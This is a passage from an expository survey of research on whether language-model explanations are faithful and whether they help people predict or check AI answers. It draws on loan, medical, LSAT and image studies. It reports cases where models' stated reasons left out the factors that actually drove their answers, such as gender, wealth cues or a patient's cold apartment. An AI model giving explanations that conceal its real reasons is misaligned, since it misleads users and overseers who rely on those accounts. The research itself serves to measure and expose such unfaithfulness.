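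A reason can also support both answers. In a similar example from Miller, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened a door rather than leaving it closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for both. "Your 48-month term was too long" fails in the same way when the foil is referral. The check is to look up the feature's attribution for both outputs, not just for the fact. (For free-text reasons, some researchers score how well a rationale rules out the other answers.)

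Finally, the explanation may cite a true difference that the model didn't use. Suppose loan officers prefer applicants who have been in their jobs for at least a year. The applicant's seven months in the job would then be a sensible reason to refuse the application rather than refer it. But the classifier has no employment input, so changing the employment date and rerunning the classifier wouldn't change either score.

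*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) reports a similar check on six open language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each model read several short profiles, answered a question by choosing one, and named something it said was missing from a profile it had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact.

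For the other complaints, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked again. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had rejected a film because its profile didn't mention the director's death. After Rastogi inserted a sentence about the death, the model chose that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't change its answer.

With three models and four candidates, the model switched to the rejected candidate after the relevant sentence but not the irrelevant one in 25 of about 380 cases, and did the reverse in 7. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference with three other models or with six candidates was not. The strongest result was unrelated to the stated reason. With six candidates, an irrelevant sentence led the model to choose the candidate it was attached to more often when the model had named that candidate than when it hadn't mentioned it (36 cases against 9). Without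 this control, researchers could mistake a general disturbance for evidence that the reason mattered.

A model that keeps its answer after the stated fault in the rejected candidate is fixed may still have given a real reason, because the candidate can have other faults. If the question asks which film's director died later, and the model rejects one film because its director's date of death is missing, adding an early date fixes that fault without making the film the right answer.

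### The same loan in both formats

People often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out. The two can cite different features even when they concern the same pair of outputs. Suppose the lender reruns the three-output classifier with shorter terms and changes nothing else:

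| Term | Refuse | Refer | Approve | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.13 | Refuse |
| 42 months | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.14 | Refer |
| 24 months | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | Approve |

Asking for a 42-month term would have sent the application to a loan officer. Suppose raising the balance would also have worked, but only if it reached €1,050. By Gower's distance, that change in the balance is three times as large as the change in the term (0.10 against 0.03), so the minimal counterfactual cites the term. Yet the contrast between refusal and referral was due to the balance, and the term contributed nothing to it.

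Both explanations can be right because they make different comparisons. SHAP compares 48 months with the terms of other applicants, many of whom ask for around 24 months. The gap between refusal and referral is 0.15 at both lengths, so the term's contribution cancels. The counterfactual compares 48 months with 42, and this classifier favours referral for medium-length loans.

An applicant who reads only the contrast may spend months saving when a slightly shorter loan would have been enough. One who reads only the counterfactual may conclude that the balance didn't matter. The lender can confirm the counterfactual with a single run of the classifier, but the contrast also depends on the choice of attribution method and comparison group.

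## Measuring causes and predicting behaviour from explanations

A classifier with three inputs is easy to rerun and break down into feature weights, but a language model that judges a patient or a job applicant may read a page of text and give several reasons in one paragraph. Researchers test such explanations in two main ways. One is to measure how much each fact in the input affects the answer and compare that with the facts the explanation mentions. The other is to show the explanation to an observer and test whether it helps the observer predict the model's other answers.

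### Comparing effects with mentions

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 who was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

Their method turns this kind of comparison into a score:

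1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question once for each concept, replacing or removing that concept and keeping the rest.
3. The explained model answers the original and each rewritten version 50 times.
4. The researchers estimate each concept's effect from how far the answers shift.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and judges which concepts each one presents as an influence. The share of explanations that do so is the concept's mention rate.
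6. The score is the correlation between effect and mention rate across the concepts in the question.

A score of 1 means mention rates rise in step with effects. A negative score means the explanations tend to mention concepts with smaller effects more often. The test used on CLUE works similarly, but it inserts random words instead of changing whole concepts.

The effect in step 4 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

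effect = Σ *P*new(answer) × ln [*P*new(answer) / *P*old(answer)]

If removing a concept changes the probabilities of two answers from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.60 and 0.40, the effect is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the probabilities don't change, the effect is 0. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate, so Matton and colleagues fit one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that concepts of the same type, such as demographic facts, have effects of similar size.

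### The cold apartment

One of their questions comes from a US medical licensing exam. A confused 38-year-old man arrives at the emergency room with a body temperature of 32°C. His apartment was cold because its windows had stayed open overnight, and he had started a new drug ten days earlier. The model has to choose which of four drugs caused his condition. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

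| Concept | Effect on the answer | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Living conditions (the cold apartment) | 1.32 | 0.16 |
| Medical history | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Medication history | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Mental status | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Reason for the visit | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Vital signs | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Physical examination | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The score is −0.29. Claude's explanations left out the most influential concept 84% of the time and the second most influential 36% of the time. They always cited the physical examination, which had little influence.

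The score is very uncertain, with a 90% credible interval from −0.82 to 0.17. It also depends on a single concept, the cold apartment. Without it, the plain correlation for the other eight is about +0.16. Some of the small effects may also be underestimates. The man came to hospital because he was confused, and Matton and colleagues suspect that when GPT-4o deleted the reason for his visit, the model inferred it from his mental status.

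GPT-4o scored 0.29 on the same question, but all nine of its effects were between 0.02 and 0.06. Removing any one fact barely changed its answers, perhaps because the remaining facts were enough. Its score therefore reflects the order of nine near-zero effects and is weak evidence of whether the explanations were faithful.

On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, GPT-4o 0.56 and Claude 0.62. The intervals overlap heavily, so the scores can't be used to rank the models, all of which are now old.

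The individual omissions are more informative than the averages. One of the bias questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the description was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. The references to wealth had probably triggered caution learned in safety training, but none of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned wealth. GPT-3.5 had this problem less often and scored higher, but its explanations more often concealed actual social bias, which is arguably worse.

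The score also doesn't account for the direction of a factor's effect. If a low balance counted against a loan applicant and the explanation presented it as a strength, mentioning it would still raise the explanation's score.

### Texts generated from known causes

Changing one concept at a time can be ambiguous, because some facts depend on others. For example, if a university degree is added to a job applicant's CV, the work experience might need to change too. Matton and colleagues keep everything else fixed, which isolates the effect of the degree itself. Measuring its full effect would require equations for how degrees affect careers, and nobody has those for real CVs.

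Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this problem by writing the equations themselves. Each concept's value depends on the concepts that influence it, plus random noise. GPT-4o then turns the values into a text of about 300 words, using a template and a persona to make the texts more varied. To create a counterfactual, the researchers keep the noise, template and persona, change one concept, recalculate everything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. To avoid adding randomness, they set GPT-4o to produce the same text whenever the inputs are the same.

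Suppose years of experience equal twice the education level plus noise, an equation invented for this example. An applicant with education level 2 and five years of experience has a noise value of 1. Raising the education level to 3 while keeping the same noise value gives seven years of experience, and the new CV includes both changes. An editor who only added the degree would have left the experience at five years.

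The model being explained reads both versions of a text, and the difference between its outputs is the concept's effect. *LIBERTy* contains 3,247 such pairs, divided among job applications, patients' descriptions of symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work.

*LIBERTy* grades methods for estimating concept effects numerically, not written explanations. Someone could then include those estimates in the structured evidence for an explainer. The table shows averages over five explained models. "Correct order" is how often a method correctly identifies which of two changes raised an output more, so guessing would score about 0.5.

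| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Correct order (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with similarity learned from the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the model's internal state (symptom data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

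Matching compares the model's output on the original text with its output on an existing text that has the changed value of the concept but is otherwise similar. The best version got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. It did much better on a small classifier trained for the task (0.88) than on GPT-4o (0.70), so a record of concept effects would be least reliable for models like GPT-4o, where it is most needed.

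Counterfactuals written by a language model did no better than guessing, although they had beaten matching on an older benchmark where human editors wrote the reference counterfactuals. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editing well, which helps less when the reference comes from equations. Matching also has an advantage here because its candidate texts come from the same equations as the test texts. The poor result is a reason for caution about *Walk the Talk?*, which relies on GPT-4o's rewriting. It doesn't refute the method, because Matton and colleagues want to keep the other concepts fixed.

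Toker and colleagues also report that models without task-specific training react less to demographic facts, probably because of their safety training. For job applications, changing the applicant's gender moved GPT-4o's output by 0.208, compared with 0.361 to 0.432 for three trained classifiers. But changing a nurse's race moved GPT-4o's output by 0.724, more than any trained classifier's.

### Chains of counterfactuals

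In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to show how a model combines concepts, which a list of separate effects doesn't reveal. They use a graph with arrows from some concepts to others and finally to the answer.

The explained model proposes the concepts itself and labels which answers each one supports in each text. The original texts contain too few combinations of concepts to separate those that usually occur together, such as headache and sensitivity to light. The model therefore rewrites a text to change one concept, then rewrites the result to change another, and so on for 11 rounds. The method keeps a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. An existing causal discovery algorithm then draws the arrows.

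There is no true map to compare the result with, so the researchers tested whether the concepts with arrows into the answer predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. Those concepts were better predictors for all three models on all three tasks, by 2 to 8 percentage points. For Gemini 2 Flash's diagnoses, their accuracy was 67%, compared with an average of 61% for the other sets. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the average includes many poor sets of concepts. Even at 67% accuracy, a third of the diagnoses are not predicted correctly.

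A more basic problem is that the model being explained labels the concepts, writes the altered texts and supplies the labels used to decide whether those texts pass. If its labels misstate the concepts it detects in a text, the error becomes part of the map. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside checks.

### Predicting a model's answers to new questions

If an explanation gives the real reasons for an answer, it should help people predict the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers had long applied this idea, called *counterfactual simulatability*, to other kinds of explanation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues first applied it to free-text explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023).

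In one of their examples, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it said that pork belly is not hard to find. The explanation was sensible but still gave readers a false idea of how GPT-4 would behave.

For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten follow-up questions. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. A follow-up is *simulatable* if the explanation implies an answer. There are two scores:

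precision = simulatable follow-ups where the model gives the implied answer / all simulatable follow-ups

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of simulatable follow-ups

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten follow-up questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Its generality is higher if the six questions cover different subjects. An explanation based on the premise that humans don't eat meat would apply to more varied questions than one based on the premise that Muslims don't eat pork.

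On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, GPT-4's precision was 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained its answer afterwards. To check the measure, Chen and colleagues forced models to justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure detects bad explanations. Human ratings of plausibility were almost unrelated to precision (correlations of about 0.01 to 0.02). Training a model to write explanations that people like would therefore not necessarily make its behaviour easier to predict.

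In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer outputs, where nobody can predict the exact wording. They split each explanation into small units, such as "include the key event", and counted how many the model followed in its output for a new input. GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions.

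The medical figures are less reliable, because the language model split the explanations correctly only 57% of the time, compared with 96% for news. Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the low precision to the model's behaviour, since outputs written with the explanation in view scored 1.00. The news figures have a different weakness, which is that almost any summary includes the key event, so a reader would expect it without an explanation. Precision alone doesn't measure how much the explanation adds to what the reader could already predict.

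### Eighteen models and five predictors

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* fills this gap by having observers predict each answer both with and without the explanation. The observers, called predictors, are five language models. They try to predict the answers of 18 explained models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. (Four of the five predictors are also among the 18.)

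The questions come from seven public datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees who quit, and moral dilemmas. The model being explained reads a record, such as a description of a patient or employee, then gives a yes-or-no answer and explains it. A predictor sees that record and answer, then predicts the model's answer for a second record. In most datasets, the second record is also real and differs from the first in at most two features, which avoids the odd sentences that random word insertions create. Each dataset supplies 1,000 pairs.

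The main measure is the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, they reduce its errors from 30 to 21 per 100 answers, and the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, since it removes the same share of the errors.

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | With explanation | NSG |
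|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The gain was positive for all 18 models, and the table includes the lowest and highest. Very small models did worst, but size made little difference beyond that. The subject mattered more: the gain averaged 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so its explanations made predictions worse.

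Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes in the answer when they have no explanation. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B predicted a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% of the time with one. A note that small differences rarely change the answer might achieve some of the same improvement.

Better predictors also benefited less from explanations, which raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of 34%) and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2% (an NSG of 23%). The gain might be smaller still with a current frontier model as the predictor.

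The study calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The percentages overstate how often explanations mislead, because the definition also covers cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation.

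Inconsistent answers explain only some of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, but the actual figure was 35.6%.

### More confident but hardly more accurate

People benefited much less in a study from January 2026. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. (Some of the extra confidence may have come simply from seeing the question a second time.)

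The results varied with how the researchers produced the follow-up. When the follow-up added a fact, accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.82. When it reversed an assumption in the original question, accuracy rose from 0.36 to 0.40, which is still worse than guessing. For follow-ups written by GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.54.

The volunteers' written comments help explain the pattern. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up, but not when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't addressed. Sometimes they led people away from a correct guess. In one such case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that it would also judge police work dangerous.

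### Do the two studies conflict?

On the scale used for the 18 models, the volunteers' gain is 0.020 / 0.386, or about 5%.

| | *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Hong and Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Explained models | 18 models, mostly from 2025 | GPT-4 |
| Questions | Mostly records with a fixed set of features | General-knowledge questions |
| Observers | Five language models | 28 people |
| Accuracy without and with explanations | 64–75% and 70–82% | 61% and 63% |
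| Normalized gain | 11–37% | 5% |

The findings are compatible because the studies differ in so many ways. The results probably differ partly because of the type of question. The same few features recur across a set of medical records, so an explanation that cites high blood pressure gives the observer a rule to apply to the next patient. An explanation about school lunches helps little with a question that depends on a new fact. Chance may also have played a part. With 700 predictions from 28 people, the measured gain could easily be a few points too low or too high.

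How much an explanation helps probably also depends on the observer. Hong and Roth gave the same kinds of follow-up questions to two language models acting as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, far more than the volunteers' 2 points. Some of this difference may come from the scoring, because the judges could apparently decline to guess, and an explanation might lead them to answer more often. On the questions that people also answered, a language-model judge agreed with their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. The 11–37% gains are therefore poor evidence of how much the same explanations would help a person.

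Testing people on the medical and employment records, and testing the five predictors on the general-knowledge questions, would separate the effect of the observer from the effect of the question. Neither study tests whether explanations improve people's own decisions.

### From useful to faithful

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour. Even if that is true, an explanation can help without being faithful. Suppose the lender uses a language model to assess applications, and the model explains a refusal by saying that long loans are risky for people with little money in their account. Any banker could have written this without seeing the model, but it would still help an observer, because most sensible lenders behave roughly that way.

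The study tests this possibility by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If only general knowledge mattered, the substitutes should work equally well.

| Family of the explained model | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
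| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

The models' own explanations were better than the substitutes in every family, and the differences are statistically significant. But the substitutes provided 88–95% of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was available to a model that had seen only the question and the answer.

The shared part may still be faithful. Two models trained on similar text may reach an answer for the same reasons, and then each can describe the other's reasons correctly. The comparison can't distinguish this from a case where both models recite a textbook rule that neither used.

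The researchers attribute the extra 1.7 to 4.3 points to privileged self-knowledge, meaning information a model has about itself that outsiders lack. Some of this advantage could come from private reasoning text, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest. Each model may also have stable habits that explain the gain. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the person had joined, while Claude cited low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. The two models then gave different answers for an employee with more education and longer service. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's. GPT-5.2 may have observed something about its own decision, or it may simply tend to emphasise length of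 service both when it decides and when it explains. Any self-knowledge is limited, since models rarely find the smallest change that would flip their own answers.

Hong and Roth interpret their own results more cautiously, stating that an explanation can make a model easier to predict even if it is a justification invented after the answer.

Using both kinds of test on the same explanations would catch more errors than either would alone. Claude's explanations for the confused patient usually omitted the cold apartment. They might still help an observer predict Claude's answers for most similar patients, and fail only for one who had spent the night in a warm room. Measuring the effect of each concept reveals that omission. A prediction test can catch an explanation that cites the right concept but gets the direction of its effect wrong.

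A stricter test would train the explained model on a rule that can't be guessed from general knowledge. The lender could train a language model to refuse 48-month loans but approve otherwise identical 54-month ones. Another model, asked to explain a refusal, would probably write that the term was too long, and an observer who believed that would expect the 54-month application to be refused too. The trained model's own explanation would correct this prediction only if it included the actual rule.

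## Experiments with people who rely on explanations

A loan officer using a classifier has to decide whether to accept its answer on the current application, and rarely has to predict what it would do with another. Experiments on this kind of decision give people a task, show them an AI system's answer with or without an explanation, and record what they decide.

### What the experiments measure

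Most of them report some of these measures:

- *Accuracy* is the share of people's final decisions that are right.
- *Agreement* is the share of the AI's correct answers that people accept.
- *Recovery* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replace with the right one.
- *Confidence* or *trust* is a rating, usually from 1 to 5.

If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the first three are linked:

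accuracy = *a* × agreement + (1 − *a*) × recovery

Suppose loan officers review 100 applications, and the classifier is right on 60 and wrong on 40. With invented counts:

| What the officers see | Trust | Recommendations followed | Agreement | Recovery | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.2 | 62 | 42 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 62 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 4.1 | 82 | 52 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 62 |
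| With an explanation that exposes errors | 3.6 | 68 | 52 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 76 |

The persuasive explanation raises trust the most but doesn't increase the number of correct decisions, because the officers accept ten more right recommendations and ten more wrong ones. An explanation that quotes the record can expose an error in it. If a clerk typed a balance of €15,000 as €150, an officer with the bank statement at hand will notice the mistake in a letter that cites the balance, but not in one that gives an invented reason about the applicant's job.

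People can make more accurate decisions with explanations without getting better at judging the AI's advice. When the AI is more accurate than they are, they gain by following it more often, even blindly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, so following it every time would have scored 75%. People made the right choice 61.8% of the time with its overall advice alone, and 66.9% when they also got explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The added information changed how often they followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

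Confidence is the least informative of the four. The 28 volunteers who tried to predict GPT-4's answers became much more confident but hardly more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes similar experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations raised confidence in AI answers without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

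Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, ran three experiments with science and engineering students, who earned 10 shekels per correct answer.

The first experiment used puzzles from the RAVEN dataset, in which the solver picks the missing panel of a three-by-three grid of shapes from eight candidates. Twenty-seven students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image regions that most affected a vision model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the AI's answer, then slipped to 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after they saw the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

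The other two experiments gave each group of 20 students one kind of support. One gave 100 students ten puzzles each and included a group without AI. The other gave 80 students ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. In both experiments, the AI was right on six of the ten items.

| Support | Puzzle accuracy | Puzzle recovery | LSAT accuracy | LSAT recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
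| AI's answer only | 53.5% | – | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| With a language model's explanation | 57.0% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| With a heatmap | 55.0% | – | – | – |
| With an expert's explanation | – | – | 55.5% | 36.2% |

(A dash means Cohen and colleagues didn't test the combination or gave the result only in a chart.) Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles.

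The group that saw the LSAT explanations was the only one in its experiment to score above the AI's own 60%. It also had the highest agreement (89.2%) and the highest recovery. Explanations that were only persuasive would have raised agreement but lowered recovery.

The puzzle result is weaker than it looks. Each group gave only 80 answers to items that the AI had got wrong, so the recovery rates amount to 13 answers against 30. Cohen and colleagues conclude that explanations substantially suppress recovery, and report a highly significant difference across conditions (p < .001). However, that test has the same statistic as the one for accuracy, and it compares six groups when only five took part, so the p-value for recovery may be wrong. (The LSAT tests for recovery and accuracy also share a statistic.)

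The groups also solved different puzzles. Claude supplied the answers for the explanation group, and a small vision network supplied them for the probability group. The researchers picked ten puzzles for each group, six of which the model had answered correctly. Claude's four mistakes may have been harder to spot than the network's.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped so much more on the LSAT because a text about an argument is already in the right form, whereas readers have to translate a text about shapes back into a picture, which strains memory. Students may also have been able to check the LSAT explanations but not the ones about shapes. Comparing a sentence about an argument with the argument takes a few seconds, but checking a claim about shapes across nine panels takes almost as much work as solving the puzzle.

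Checking probably explains part of the contrast, but the expert explanations are evidence that it doesn't explain all of it. Students who read these short texts about the same arguments reached only 55.5%. The difference in prompts may be another cause. For the LSAT, ChatGPT-5 wrote one or two sentences about every option, so a student could read about the right answer even when the AI had chosen a wrong one. For the puzzles, Claude justified only its own choice. Showing LSAT students only the text for the option the AI chose would help separate these causes.

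The two tasks also used different kinds of probabilities. On the puzzles, they came from the network's output scores, which tended to be lower when it was wrong. On the LSAT, they were ChatGPT-5's own confidence estimates, which were often very high whether or not its answers were right. Neither set was calibrated. The LSAT probabilities contained little information about whether an answer was right, so the poor result there doesn't show that probabilities are useless for verbal tasks.

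Where the probabilities were informative, a simple rule based on them did better than the students. The rule accepted the network's answer if the probabilities of the top two options differed by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's answer. Applied afterwards to the probability group's answers, it scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students.

### Scores for whether an explanation fits the image

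Blind and low-vision people can use vision-language models to ask about photos, but they can't compare a model's explanation with the photo. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tried to help by showing people scores for the explanation's quality.

*Visual fidelity* measures whether the image confirms the visual details in the explanation. GPT-4o turns the details into yes-or-no questions and answers them using the image. The score is the share of questions answered yes. The study of harmful memes uses a similar check.

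*Contrastiveness* measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. GPT-4o hides the answers wherever the text mentions them and writes each possible answer as a sentence. An entailment model then estimates how strongly the text supports each sentence:

contrastiveness = *P*(text supports the chosen answer) / Σ *P*(text supports each possible answer)

In one example, a model said that a photo showed noon, when the right answer was afternoon. It cited a clock on a building, without giving the time, and shadows that supposedly put the sun at its peak. Visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" with probability 0.98, but also supported "afternoon" with 0.72 and another option with 0.01, so contrastiveness was 0.98 / 1.71, or 0.57. The product of the two scores was 0.29, low enough to give users reason to doubt the answer.

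The scores estimate whether the answer is right better than most earlier scores do, but they are still poorly calibrated. Across three models and three datasets, the expected calibration error averaged 0.279 for visual fidelity, 0.254 for contrastiveness, 0.234 for their product and 0.197 for their average. Three existing scores for explanations had errors from 0.275 to 0.357. For LLaVA, one of the three models, He and colleagues also tested the probability the model gave to its own answer. This probability was far better calibrated than the product on the easier dataset (0.046 against 0.164) but far worse on the hardest one (0.356 against 0.144).

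Paid online participants then judged LLaVA's answers to 100 questions without seeing the images. LLaVA had answered half of the questions correctly. Each condition had 30 participants, who judged ten answers each and could say they were unsure.

| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy (excluding "unsure") | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
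| A random score | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Both scores | 66.4% | 48.7% | 11.3% |
| Their product | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |

The random score, used as a control, cut people's acceptance of wrong answers by ten points, about two-thirds of the reduction with the product. Much of the product's reduction could therefore come from showing people any number that is sometimes low. But the random score also made people reject more right answers, and accuracy hardly changed. The product's 11-point gain in accuracy, however, depends on what the score measures.

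Describing visual fidelity in words worked better than showing it as a number. When participants saw a few details that GPT-4o had confirmed and a few that it hadn't, their accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 62.9% when they saw the number, and they accepted 45.3% of wrong answers, compared with 58.7%. A lender could do something similar by marking which sentences of a letter the record supports. For contrastiveness, listing the other answers that the text supported worked slightly worse than showing the number.

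The checker, GPT-4o, was much better at the task than LLaVA, the model it checked. On the larger set from which these questions came, GPT-4o answered 91.0% correctly and LLaVA 69.6%, so a user with access to GPT-4o should have asked it directly. Smaller checkers gave similar scores, but He and colleagues didn't test those scores on people. The scores also don't measure faithfulness, since they compare the text only with the photo and the possible answers.

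### A chatbot that expands counterfactuals into advice

Minimal counterfactuals, such as "A lower body mass index would have changed the prediction", are so terse that they leave patients unsure what to do. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) connects a neural network that predicts heart-disease risk to a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot. The search library DiCE finds changes that lower the predicted risk, using only factors a patient can alter. The chatbot turns these changes into steps, gives reasons and answers follow-up questions. Users can also move sliders on charts and watch the predicted risk change.

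Thirty-four people without technical knowledge of AI tried it, playing patients. Of these, 28 correctly identified why a patient's risk was high, 32 found ways to lower it, and 30 worked out the effect of a specific change. The 20 who had used chatbots before scored about 19% higher than the 14 novices, a significant difference. The experienced users also asked more follow-up questions, and 65% of them used the charts to check the advice, compared with 29% of novices. Novices reported slightly more trust and slightly less understanding, but neither difference was significant.

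Bhattacharya and colleagues see signs of over-reliance among the novices but acknowledge that they didn't measure it. Measuring it would have required some bad advice for people to reject, and they noticed none in the conversations. The study also had no group that received the counterfactuals without the chatbot, so the high success rates can't be credited to the chatbot.

The design also mixes DiCE's result, which concerns the network, with steps for losing weight that come from GPT-4 Turbo's general knowledge. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend rules that correct any counterfactual that makes no medical sense, such as advice to an overweight young patient to exercise less. Such rules protect the patient, but if the network does lower its prediction for less exercise, the corrected text hides a serious fault in the network.

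### Experts and laypeople rate the same evidence

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of wording the same evidence. The study used 20 exchanges between users and an older system that explained loan and diabetes predictions with fixed templates. A GPT model, instructed to add nothing, rewrote each of the system's answers from the same information. Nine experts and 11 laypeople then rated both versions from 1 to 5.

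Both groups found the rewritten answers much more useful (4.19 against 2.94 for experts, 3.94 against 2.49 for laypeople). They disagreed about factual correctness:

| Type of explanation | Experts: template / rewritten | Laypeople: template / rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 4.55 / 2.35 | 3.91 / 3.29 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.49 / 3.68 | 3.17 / 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 / 4.20 | 3.17 / 3.80 |
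| Background knowledge | 4.52 / 4.60 | 4.09 / 4.29 |

The experts' differences were statistically significant for every type except background knowledge, while none of the laypeople's were. The experts marked the SHAP texts down most, and some of those texts did contain errors. The system's bar chart had a reversed axis, so that bars on the positive side always favoured a good outcome, but the model sometimes interpreted them in the usual way even though its instructions explained the reversal. Laypeople still tended to prefer the rewritten SHAP answers.

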